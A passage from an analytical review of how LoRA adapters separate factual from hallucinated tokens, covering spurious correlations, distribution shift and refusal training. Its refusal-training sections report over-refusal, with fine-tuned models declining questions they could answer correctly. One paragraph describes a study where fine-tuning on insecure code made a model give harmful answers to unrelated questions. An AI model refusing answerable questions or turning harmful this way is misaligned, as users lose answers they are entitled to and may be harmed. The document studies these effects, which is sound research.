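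Liao and Yu split the adapter's output, rather than its weights, into a part from the initial A and a part from changes to A. The part from the initial A was larger in both Llama models they examined, which had 1 and 8 billion parameters. None of these studies measured factuality or trained token classifiers. They therefore support the inference more strongly for SFT and DPO than for SOPL, which trains a classifier, and they don't show how A behaves under TOPL.

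Zhu and colleagues explain that LoRA can work well even if A hardly changes, because B can learn to use whatever information a random A retains. Freezing B usually does more harm than freezing A, because it restricts the possible outputs, while freezing A discards part of the input that may be redundant. *TLoRA* (2026) describes an earlier method, LoRA-FA, as performing about as well as ordinary LoRA without ever training A.

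An untrained A can generalise better to unfamiliar data than a trained one. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on one style of picture, such as cartoons, and tested it on other styles. On one collection, out-of-distribution accuracy was 75.8% with a frozen random A and 56.4% with ordinary LoRA. On a second it was 77.7% against 74.5%, but on a third the frozen A did worse, with 72.6% against 75.6%. Training fewer weights leaves less room for overfitting, which may explain the two gains. At least in these tasks, models could generalise well without A learning to separate anything.

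The choice of A can still matter. When Yin and colleagues replaced the random A with one that preserves as much of the variation in the model's hidden states as possible, accuracy on commonsense questions rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points. This is compatible with the idea that TOPL benefits from its A, but Yin and colleagues chose input directions that preserve information in general, not ones that separate correct from incorrect tokens.

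### Two possible sources of TOPL's score

TOPL could have raised its LoRA-A score in two ways. Training may have turned the rows of A towards the difference between factual and hallucinated tokens. Or the adapters in earlier layers may have pushed the two groups of hidden states so far apart that even a random A in a later layer would separate them. In the uniform example, a random A would reach 0.754 if the class averages were about 31 standard deviations apart. TOPL's separation increases from early to late layers, which fits both explanations, because more adapters have changed the hidden states that later layers receive.

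Huang and colleagues don't say whether they projected hidden states from the pretrained or the fine-tuned model. If they used the pretrained model, TOPL's higher score must come from A. If they used the fine-tuned model, the score reflects both A and the changes fine-tuning made to the hidden states. To measure how much each contributes, one could apply an untrained A to TOPL's hidden states, and TOPL's trained A to the pretrained model's hidden states.

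The heatmaps may already help show how much the score depends on A. The query, key and value modules of a layer all take the same input vector, so any difference between their scores must come from their A matrices. Large differences within a layer would suggest that A matters. Small differences would suggest either that the score depends mostly on the hidden states or that the three matrices have learned similar directions.

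### From four numbers to one score

AUROC needs one score per token, but a rank-4 matrix A produces four numbers, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they combine them. They could have trained a small probe on all four, averaged the four separate AUROCs, or taken the best one. In the uniform example, a single row that keeps an average share of the squared distance gives an AUROC of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the best combination of four. Picking the best row for each module would also raise scores by chance, especially if rows that rank the tokens the wrong way round can be reversed.

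Scores for single rows can also depend on the choice of A and B. *W2T* (2026) points out that many different pairs of A and B give exactly the same product BA. For example, replacing two rows of A with their sum and difference, and adjusting B to compensate, would leave the fine-tuned model's behaviour unchanged but could change each row's AUROC. A probe that finds the best linear combination of all four numbers avoids this problem because the same combinations remain available after the replacement.

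The score also depends on which tokens went into the calculation, which Huang and colleagues don't specify either. If they used FAVA's training examples, TOPL had an advantage, since it had already learned from those labels. Held-out FAVA passages would be fairer, but the LoRA-A score would then measure separation on the kind of data used in training, while the factuality score measures performance on unfamiliar data. Labelled tokens from new kinds of documents would show whether the separation carries over.

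Later tokens in a false phrase are also easier to classify than the first, because the model has already processed the start of the error. A high AUROC could come mainly from these later tokens. When generating text, a model has to avoid the first wrong token, so a separate score for first tokens would be more relevant to generation.

The ± figures are not defined. They are probably standard deviations across layers and modules, which would fit the wide variation in TOPL's heatmap. If so, they don't show how much the average would change in a new training run with a different random A. In the uniform example, the random draw alone gives a single module's score a standard deviation of about 0.03. Averaging over many modules reduces this, but perhaps by less than it would if their scores were independent. *MASA* (2025) found that, in a fine-tuned model, the outputs of A were more alike between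 adjacent layers than the outputs of the whole adapter were.

### Layers and modules

TOPL's average leaves out the last six layers, which the other three methods' averages include. This mismatch could make TOPL's lead look larger or smaller than it is. Averaging all four methods over the first 30 layers would remove the mismatch.

An average also gives every layer the same weight, although some layers affect what the model writes more than others. When Huang and colleagues trained TOPL with adapters in different ranges of layers, adapters in the middle layers improved factuality most. Adding early layers helped further, despite their weak separation, while adding the final layers helped little or did harm.

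*AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) compares modules in a different kind of hallucination detector, which suggests how much the choice of module could matter. For each answer, the detector calculates how one training step on that answer would change the model's weight matrices. A classifier then labels the answer as faithful or hallucinated, based on how unevenly the change is spread and how far it rotates each matrix. The table shows the classifier's average balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, over four question-answering datasets. In every row except the last, the classifier uses a single type of module from the later layers. "Gate", "up" and "down" are the three modules of the MLP.

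| Module | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| Attention output | 0.752 | 0.770 |
| MLP gate | 0.741 | 0.766 |
| MLP up | 0.724 | 0.774 |
| MLP down | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| Key | 0.693 | 0.709 |
| Query | 0.675 | 0.738 |
| All modules, all layers | 0.816 | 0.839 |

On Llama, the best and worst modules differ by 0.105 when averaged across the four datasets, but by 0.029 on the dataset used for training. The difference on new datasets alone is probably larger than 0.105, because the average includes the training dataset. Layer depth matters about as much as the choice of module, since MLP modules from early layers give 0.673 and those from the last layers give 0.765.

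These figures show that modules that look almost equally good on familiar data can differ considerably on new data. They don't show which modules should have high LoRA-A scores, because Zhang and colleagues classify whole answers using weight changes, not tokens using hidden states. For Huang and colleagues' adapters, an average over all modules could hide a strong relation between separation and generalisation in a few modules, or show a relation that most modules don't have.

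## The argument from spurious correlations

Huang and colleagues suggest that models with weak separation tend to do poorly on unfamiliar text because weak separation makes them more likely to rely on spurious correlations. They offer this as a possibility and didn't test whether any of their models relied on such correlations.

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Fine-tuning leads a model to use whichever available features best predict the training signal.
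2. If the model can't easily tell factual from hallucinated tokens, other features predict the signal better, and the model uses those.
3. The other features stop being informative on new kinds of text.

Weak separation would therefore lead to poor OOD results. Experiments with older language models support much of this reasoning, but they measure how easily a model can detect a feature before fine-tuning, whereas the LoRA-A score comes from trained adapters.

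### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier receives two measurements of each token in a summary. The first, the true feature, is how well the token agrees with the source document. It would be low for "October" where the source has "November". The second is how unusual the wording is, a spurious cue that happens to mark the planted errors in the training data. Within each class, the two measurements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are T apart on the true feature and C apart on the cue.

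The best linear classifier for this training data weights each measurement by its distance:

score = T × true feature + C × cue

The average scores of the two classes then differ by T² + C², and the standard deviation within a class is √(T² + C²). If the cue becomes uninformative on new data, the difference shrinks to T², but the standard deviation stays the same because the cue still adds noise. If the cue reverses, so that unusual wording now marks factual tokens, the difference is T² − C². Dividing by the standard deviation gives

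distance in training = √(T² + C²)

distance with an uninformative cue = T² / √(T² + C²)

distance with a reversed cue = (T² − C²) / √(T² + C²)

The bell-curve formula turns these distances into AUROCs. In both rows of this table, the cue alone has an AUROC of 0.90 in training, which means that C is about 1.81:

| True feature alone | Both features, training data | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed |
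|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

When the true feature is weak, the classifier weights the cue about five times as heavily as the true feature. It does well in training, but its accuracy falls close to chance once the cue stops working. When the true feature is strong, the classifier weights the two equally and keeps most of its accuracy. So far the example fits Huang and colleagues' argument.

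Strong separation on the true feature limits the damage from a spurious cue but doesn't remove it, because the classifier still uses the cue. The weight on the cue is 1.81 in both rows, and only the weight on the true feature changes. Even in the better case, the AUROC falls to 0.82, while the true feature alone would have given 0.90.

The example also shows a problem with the LoRA-A score. A classifier that used only a true feature with an AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.90 both in training and on the new data. The classifier in the top row also scores 0.90 in training, so the training score can't distinguish the two. The argument depends on how separable the true feature is, but an AUROC for factual against hallucinated tokens also reflects every other cue that happens to predict the labels.

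A spurious cue could even reverse the expected relation, so that the adapter with the higher AUROC generalises worse. Suppose one adapter relies on a true feature with an AUROC of 0.60 and a cue with an AUROC of 0.74. Its combined AUROC would be about 0.75, like TOPL's, but would fall to 0.54 if the cue became uninformative. If a second adapter relied only on the true feature and had an AUROC of 0.627, like SFT's, its AUROC would not change.

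TOPL is also more exposed than SFT to cues in planted errors, because any feature that marks these errors helps lower its training loss. If SFT uses only the unaltered passages, it can't learn what planted errors look like, though it could pick up other correlations from FAVA, such as the tone of a blog article. Huang and colleagues don't specify which correlations the weaker methods depend on.

### Which features do fine-tuned models use?

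Early evidence on this question came from BERT, a language model from 2018. After being fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the examples with this kind of overlap were labelled "entailment". The fine-tuned model didn't use the true feature, who did what to whom, even though it was easy to separate in BERT's hidden states, where probes could recover it with more than 90% accuracy.

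Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that generalisation depends on how easy the true feature is to extract compared with the spurious one. They measured this with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. A feature has a low MDL if a classifier learns to detect it accurately from few examples. AUROC doesn't measure how many examples the classifier needed, so it can't replace MDL. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) notes that ordinary probing can also produce paradoxical results.

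Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious cue was always the presence of the number 2. Some training sequences were counterexamples, meaning they contained the cue but broke the true rule. When the rule was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to detect as the cue, the network learned it perfectly once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, which took about a thousand times as many bits to describe as the cue, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

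Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences. They built 20 datasets of artificial English, each with one grammatical rule and one cue. In one dataset, for example, the rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the cue was that grammatical sentences were longer. Each of the initial 2,000 training sentences either followed the rule and contained the cue, or did neither. The researchers then replaced up to half of these sentences with counterexamples and recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect.

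The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models followed the rule even if the training data contained no counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues point out that they didn't establish causation, which would require changing how extractable a feature is and then repeating the fine-tuning.

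A similar pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own text. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the model earned a reward for writing positively if the rating was above 6 and negatively otherwise. The cue was the word "review" before the rating.

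When training included no counterexamples, average reward on prompts that separated the true feature from the cue was higher if the true feature was relatively easy to extract. On three tasks of increasing difficulty, GPT-2 needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50% to do well on prompts with only the cue. Results were mixed on prompts with only the true feature, which never occurred in training. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs where training had broadly worked.

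These results support the view that models rely on easy-to-extract features over hard-to-extract ones. But they can't explain the differences between Huang and colleagues' four methods. All four started from the same pretrained Qwen3-8B, so the distinction between factual and hallucinated tokens was equally extractable for each before training. The difference has to come from the training, for instance from labels that mark exactly which tokens are wrong. In Lovering and colleagues' terms, the methods differ in the evidence they provide, and the separation measured afterwards may simply be a result of that evidence.

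### Spurious cues in newer models

BERT and GPT-2 are small by current standards, but larger models also pick up spurious cues during fine-tuning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT, DPO and KTO, a related method, on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with either 10% or 90% of the training data made spurious. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%, and no method was consistently best. So there is little reason to assume that SFT or DPO is especially prone to spurious cues in general.

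Direct evidence linking spurious cues to hallucination is harder to find. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that current models rely on associations between sentence structure and subject area, and gave preliminary results in which this reliance led to hallucination.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, studied LoRA adapters themselves. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on code with hidden security flaws. The model that wrote this code had been told to behave like someone concealing malicious intent, so the training examples had more in common than the security flaws. After ordinary fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

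To remove this side effect, they found the strongest direction in each module's weight change, discarded the adapter and fine-tuned again while blocking updates along that direction. The new model gave no harmful answers and kept 98% of the first fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, the same procedure cut harmful answers to about a fifth. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing what the adapter could learn changed the model's behaviour on unrelated questions.

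An adapter could get a high LoRA-A score for the wrong reason. The strongest direction of a weight change has an input side, which determines what the module responds to. In a LoRA adapter, that input side is a combination of the rows of A. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest direction approximates the spurious factor if the factor is the same in every example, the intended task is varied, and the factor produces much larger gradients than the task does. If FAVA's planted errors share a recognisable style, as the insecure code shared a persona, the rows of A could respond to that style and separate the labelled tokens very well.

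It is not known whether the conditions hold for TOPL, since Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained models to generate text, not to label it. But the first part of their procedure needs only trained adapters, so one could compute the strongest direction in each of TOPL's modules and see which tokens score highest along it. It would be encouraging if these tokens included planted errors of every kind. If they were mostly opinions or mostly names, that would suggest TOPL had learned a spurious cue.

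### Separation and use can differ

If fine-tuned models always used the more separable features, a probe could predict what fine-tuning will do. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B in August 2026 tested this for 37 features of text, such as its language, its emotional tone and whether it makes false claims. Each experiment trained a classifier on data in which two features always went together. In one, all the passages with code were in Spanish and all the ordinary prose was in English. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code showed that it had learned the language rather than the presence of code.

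A single "strength" score for each feature predicted most contests. In pairs not used to calculate the scores, the stronger feature won 92% of the time for fine-tuned models and 97% for probes. But the two sets of scores agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across features. A feature's strength for probes closely followed how much it changed the average hidden state of the passage, while its strength for fine-tuned models depended much less on this. A feature that separates hidden states well can therefore still lose to another feature during fine-tuning.

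The size of the change in hidden states predicted fine-tuning strength better when measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered, than when averaged over the passage (0.85 against 0.63). The LoRA-A score is measured at the labelled token itself, which is one position too late to capture the model's choice of that token.

False claims were among the weakest features for both probes and fine-tuned models. Even when every sentence of a passage was false, the fine-tuned classifier could sort passages by emotional tone. This supports Huang and colleagues' concern that other cues can displace factuality. But the concern also applies to TOPL, because it too learns from labels that other features might predict. SFT and DPO mostly learned the same feature in these experiments, so changing the training objective doesn't necessarily change which cue a model learns.

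In a further experiment, the prompt named the intended feature. This usually made the fine-tuned classifier rely more on that feature but hardly changed the hidden states of the passage, so the model's use of features changed without a corresponding change in separation. The results are preliminary, because an AI system carried out much of the work. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

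Separation can also increase for a feature that a model has come to use less. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied BERT models trained to ignore known cues, such as word overlap between two sentences. The training methods first fit a weak model that relies on the cue, then discourage the main model from making the same predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov tested the resulting models on sentences designed to make the cue misleading, and trained linear probes to detect the cue in the hidden states.

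In one comparison, the model with ordinary fine-tuning answered 6.5% of the difficult examples correctly, and the best debiased model answered 57.6%. Yet the cue was easier to extract from the debiased model. The probe's compression score, which is higher when a feature takes fewer bits to describe, was 3.2 for the ordinary model and 4.7 for the debiased one. Across seven combinations of cue and dataset, robustness and extractability of the cue were positively correlated in six (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively correlated in one (−0.26). Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the values are imprecise, but the general direction is clear.

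Perhaps a model has to detect a cue to discount it. Whatever the reason, a feature's separability after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model's decisions depend on it. This objection applies a little less to the LoRA-A score than to an ordinary probe, because the adapter acts only through A's output. But B can still give little weight to the combination of A's outputs that best separates the tokens.

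The results with random labels are another reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues retrained TOPL after assigning each token a random label, so that no feature of a token could predict its label. Llama and Gemma did much worse than with the real labels, as one would expect if learning the distinction matters, but Qwen3-8B still wrote more faithful summaries than it did without fine-tuning. Part of TOPL's gain on Qwen, the only model with LoRA-A scores, may therefore not come from separating factual from hallucinated tokens. A LoRA-A score for the adapter trained on random labels would help show how large that part is.

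### Other reasons for failing on new data

The last step of the argument assumes that models with weak separation do badly on new text because the cues they learned stop working. On Qwen, however, SFT, DPO and SOPL all score at least as high on AggreFact as the model without fine-tuning. Their scores don't fall; they just improve less than TOPL's. A training method that taught the model very little would produce the same result without any spurious cue.

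A spurious cue is only one possible reason for a model to fail on new data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes dataset bias from poor extrapolation. Suppose an image classifier learns from photographs in which 90% of cats are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors. This bias may make it fail on outdoor cats, even though its training data included some. If all its training photographs were taken by day, it may also fail on photographs taken at night, because it has to extrapolate to conditions it has never encountered.

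They derived the difference from a simple linear classifier. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a limited part of the input space, so that some directions never vary. After training,

final weights = weights fixed by the training data + the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all training inputs

Pretraining affects only the initial weights, so it can change how the classifier handles anything new, but not how it handles combinations of familiar features, including biased ones.

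Experiments with image models followed this pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted photographs so that the colour correlated with the correct label in training but not in testing. Pretrained models were no more robust to this change than expected from their accuracy on the original data. When the test photographs were instead upside down, unlike any in training, pretrained models were much more robust than models trained from scratch.

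AggreFact's documents may differ from FAVA's in both ways. Some could resemble FAVA's passages but contain a different mix of names, dates and opinions. Others could be of a kind that never occurs in FAVA, and results on those may depend mostly on how much of Qwen's pretrained ability the fine-tuning preserved. TOPL might do better on them because it leaves the last six layers unchanged, regardless of how well its adapters separate factual from hallucinated tokens.

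Dividing AggreFact's documents by whether they look like FAVA's could help to distinguish these explanations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided test images in this way, training a classifier to tell the original images from the new ones and using it to pick out new images that looked like the originals. If TOPL's lead over SFT came mainly from documents that look like FAVA's, dataset bias would be a plausible reason. If it came mainly from unfamiliar documents, that would suggest extrapolation.

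Neither misleading correlations nor a lack of useful features explains some failures to generalise. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, trained new image models to copy the hidden representations of pretrained models that generalise well. On images like those used in training, linear probes worked about as well on the copies as on the originals. On shifted versions of the ImageNet photo collection, the copies had only about half of the originals' advantage over standard models. Spurious correlations can't easily explain the remaining gap, because the copies should have inherited the same correlations as the originals.

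Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors propose that networks also learn features that have no correlation with the label. Suppose a neuron starts to respond mainly to one class, say cats. Training then adjusts it mostly on pictures of cats, so it also learns to respond to whatever else they contain, such as indoor lighting. This happens even if dogs appear in the same lighting just as often. When the lighting changes, the neuron's response changes too, and the classifier makes mistakes. They proved that this can occur in a simple two-layer network, even if the true features predict every label perfectly, and that it doesn't occur in a linear one.

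In the copying experiment, the copies and the originals separated familiar classes about equally well but performed quite differently on new data. This counts against the idea that separation on familiar data predicts generalisation, though the experiment used whole images rather than tokens.

### Cues in FAVA's planted errors

No one seems to have published a test for spurious cues in Huang and colleagues' models, but FAVA contains several candidates. The table lists what Mishra and colleagues document about the planted errors and what still needs to be measured.

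| Possible cue | Documented | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and numbers | Wrong entities are one of six types of error | These tokens are more common in errors than in factual text |
| Opinionated tone | Subjective statements are another type | Tone alone predicts many of the labels |
| Negation | The example of a contradictory sentence uses "never" | Words such as "not" and "never" are more common in errors |
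| Unusual wording | Some errors describe invented things, such as Messi's "airplane kick" | The wording is recognisable without the source |
| A different writer | ChatGPT wrote the passages, and either ChatGPT or GPT-4 added the errors | Text added by GPT-4 has a detectable style |
| Position | The errors went in one type at a time | Errors cluster in certain places, such as the ends of passages |

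Opinionated tone is the best supported of these, because it was part of the instructions for creating the data. Negation is a known cue in other datasets. Mendelson and Belinkov recount that four of the ten words that best predicted a contradiction in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, were negation words. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, has a similar bias. FAVA's instructions also include writing text that contradicts evidence, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. The position cue is the most speculative, because Mishra and colleagues describe how the errors were inserted but not where they ended up.

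Memorised facts could also act as a cue. Qwen was probably trained on the Wikipedia articles behind FAVA's passages, so it could label a wrong birth date as hallucinated by checking it against the memorised date instead of the document. This would work for famous people but fail on a document about an obscure council and its bridge.

Changing the source document and leaving the passage alone would expose all of these cues at once. If the source has "November" and the passage has "October", the "October" is labelled hallucinated. Replacing every "November" in the source with "October" makes it factual without changing the passage. Each tested token then appears once in each class, with the same wording, tone, position and remembered facts. A score that ignores the source would be the same both times, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, and only a score that compares the token with the source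 could do better.

This test could give two figures for each adapter's LoRA-A score. The first would come from fitting a probe to the four numbers from A on ordinary FAVA tokens and running it on the matched pairs, which would show how far the original score depended on the source. The second would come from fitting a new probe on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest, which would show how well A separates the true feature when no other cue can help. Huang and colleagues need the second figure for their argument.

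The test works best for wrong names, dates and relations, where a small edit makes the passage true. It is harder to apply to opinions, because no simple change to the source would turn them into facts. One could drop opinions from the matched pairs, or retrain the adapters without them and see how far the LoRA-A scores fall.

The same kind of data could also be used for training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognise blond hair, which 24% of the women and 2% of the men in their original dataset had. They created matched pairs by changing only the hair colour in photographs of women. Training on 64 of these examples gave a more robust model than training on the entire original dataset. Huang and colleagues mention cleaner planted errors as a way to improve TOPL, and matched source documents would be one way to make them. If spurious cues hold back SOPL and DPO,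 both should gain more from such data than TOPL.

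## Refusal training when errors resemble recalled facts

Huang and colleagues measured separation in adapters after training, but their argument from spurious correlations concerns an earlier stage, before the model has learned which features to use. Experiments on refusal training, which fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong, come closer to testing that argument. An experimenter can measure how well a pretrained model's hidden states separate its right answers from its wrong ones, train it to refuse some of the questions it gets wrong, and then count how many new questions of that kind it refuses.

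Experiments first published in October 2025 and revised in 2026 compared two kinds of error in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one easy to separate from correct answers and one hard to separate.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but lived and worked for many years in Chicago. A model that wrongly gives Chicago as his birthplace is drawing on something it learned about him, and the error is called an *associated hallucination*. If the model names a city with no connection to Obama, one it might have named for anybody, the error is an *unassociated hallucination*.

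To sort errors into these two groups, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that the model had to choose its answer without information from them. They then compared the next-token probabilities with and without the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities. KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(p/m) over all tokens, weighted by p, where p and m are a token's probabilities under P and M. Suppose only two cities are possible, and "Chicago" has a probability of 90% with the name visible and 10% with it blocked. The divergence is then 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms). If blocking the name only lowers the probability from 30% to 20%, the divergence is 0.01. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence exceeded a threshold based on the average for correct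 answers.

The real prompts asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, in sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". For each kind of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two signals from outside the hidden states, the probability of the answer and the person's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table shows average AUROCs over five random samples of the data:

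| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden states, end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

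The bell-curve formula converts Llama's last-token results to distances of 0.7 standard deviations for associated errors and 2.1 for unassociated ones. Unlike the LoRA-A score, these results come from the position where the model predicts its answer.

The researchers explain the difference by how the model recalls facts. If the model has learned something about the person, attention carries that information from the name to the last token, whether or not the information answers the question. If it has learned little, little reaches the last token, and the hidden states for different people stay similar. In Llama's layer 25, the cosine similarity between hidden states (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.5 among unassociated errors and about 0.2 among both associated errors and correct answers.

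They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and that associated errors leave no internal cue. The second claim is too strong, because AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63 are clearly above chance. Part of the contrast also comes from how the errors were sorted. Unassociated errors are defined as those where the name has little effect on the prediction, so one would expect their last-token hidden states to differ from those of recalled facts.

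### Training on one kind of error and testing on both

The researchers then trained Llama to refuse. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with one of ten refusals, and on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. They trained another version on 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 correct answers. Each test set had 200 examples.

The version trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, a difference of three questions out of 200, so it treated associated errors just like facts. The version trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Results for Mistral were similar.

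The first version's refusal rates can be converted to an AUROC, the measure used for the probes, by assuming that it refuses whenever an internal score passes a cut-off and that this score is normally distributed with the same variance for both facts and errors. Refusing 82% of unassociated errors and 29.5% of facts then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, a little below the probe's 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC is 0.49. A probe trained on associated errors reached 0.69, so the hidden states contained some usable information, but training on unassociated errors did not teach the model to use it.

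The errors that were easier to separate before fine-tuning led to much better refusal afterwards, but the 82% and 33% are both in-distribution results, from new examples of the kind used in training with the same four types of question. They are therefore weaker evidence for Huang and colleagues' idea than they first appear. The out-of-distribution results, on the other kind of error, were 28% and 23.5%. They differ by only nine questions out of 200, which could easily be chance, so strong separation in the training data gave no clear advantage out of distribution.

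Even the in-distribution link arises partly because probe AUROC and refusal measure nearly the same thing. Each linear probe had 2,000 training examples, fewer than the 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B's hidden states, so it could almost always separate those examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The AUROC on the 200 held-out errors therefore measures how well a pattern learned from some errors carries over to others of the same kind. Refusal on new errors measures a similar carry-over in a fine-tuned model instead of a probe.

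### Popularity and diversity

With only two kinds of error, any difference between them could explain the result, and popularity is an obvious candidate. On Llama, page views alone separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, but did no better than guessing for associated errors. The first version may have learned only to refuse questions about obscure people, in which case it would answer a question about Obama whether its answer was right or wrong.

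In that case obscurity would be a spurious correlation in Huang and colleagues' sense. The model would have learned it from the *easily separable* training set, because obscurity is part of what made that set separable. Training a version on correct answers and unassociated errors about equally popular people would show how much of the 82% depends on this cue. Popularity is only partly a rival explanation, though, because training data usually contains less about obscure people, which leaves the model less to recall.

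The researchers emphasise a different property, diversity within each class. They argue that refusal carries over to new errors only if the errors in training have something in common that the model can learn. Unassociated errors do, because their hidden states cluster together, whereas associated errors vary as much as the people they concern.

A low held-out AUROC and poor refusal could arise either because associated errors differ widely from one another or because they overlap with facts. If every associated error lay far from every fact, but each in a different direction, training on 1,000 of them would not help the model recognise the next. If the errors instead sat in one tight cluster in the middle of the facts, the model could refuse them only by refusing many facts as well. A wider range of training examples might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

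The refusal experiments used a memory-saving form of LoRA at rank 8 in all attention and MLP modules, so their adapters have A matrices like those in Huang and colleagues' adapters. One could compute LoRA-A scores for these adapters and check whether the version that refuses 82% of new errors also scores higher.

### Confident errors and over-refusal

The same weakness appears when researchers split errors by the model's confidence. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls an error a delusion if the model was more confident in it than in its average correct answer. The share of errors that are delusions depends heavily on how confidence is measured, ranging from 20% to 69% for Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

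After refusal training, models still refused delusions less often than other errors. Associated errors probably overlap substantially with delusions, because in both cases the model puts most of its probability on one wrong answer. This finding therefore makes it less likely that the October 2025 result depends on blocking attention or on four types of question about people. But Xu and colleagues also found lower refusal of delusions when they asked untrained models to decline questions they couldn't answer, so part of the gap may predate training. They compared confidence, not hidden states, so their results bear on separability only indirectly.

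Overlap also affects questions the model can answer correctly. The 29.5% of correctly answered questions that Llama refused are an example of over-refusal. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes over-refusal partly to "static conflict", in which two questions can have almost the same hidden state even though the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Refusal training then teaches the model to answer one and refuse the other. The paper reports that ordinary refusal training lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%.

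They measured the conflict before fine-tuning, as the share of wrongly answered questions whose cosine similarity to at least one correctly answered question was above 0.97. This share was substantial across several models and datasets. It shows where training has to make fine distinctions, but it doesn't measure separability, since a probe might still find a direction that separates close neighbours.

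Zhu, Ma and colleagues then reduced the overlap by keeping only the correct answers the model was most certain of and the wrong answers it was least certain of. This greatly reduced the share of conflicting pairs. Their full method, which includes this selection, gave a better balance between correct answers and refusals. This goes beyond correlation because they changed the separation between the training classes while keeping the pretrained model the same.

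But the selection increased separation by leaving out the difficult cases. The errors a model is most certain of are likely to be associated errors, so this training includes few of them. The evidence from Llama suggests that the model would keep answering the questions that produce them. Over-refusal also has causes other than overlap. Some questions that a model gets wrong at first become answerable during fine-tuning but are still labelled "I don't know". In a test on Llama-3-8B, a short round of fine-tuning made the model more accurate on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong.

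### Invented people with informative surnames

None of these experiments controlled how strong the model's learned associations were. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did so in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by generating 20,000 fictional people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to particular values of these attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A person's attribute followed the surname with probability ρ (rho) and was otherwise random.

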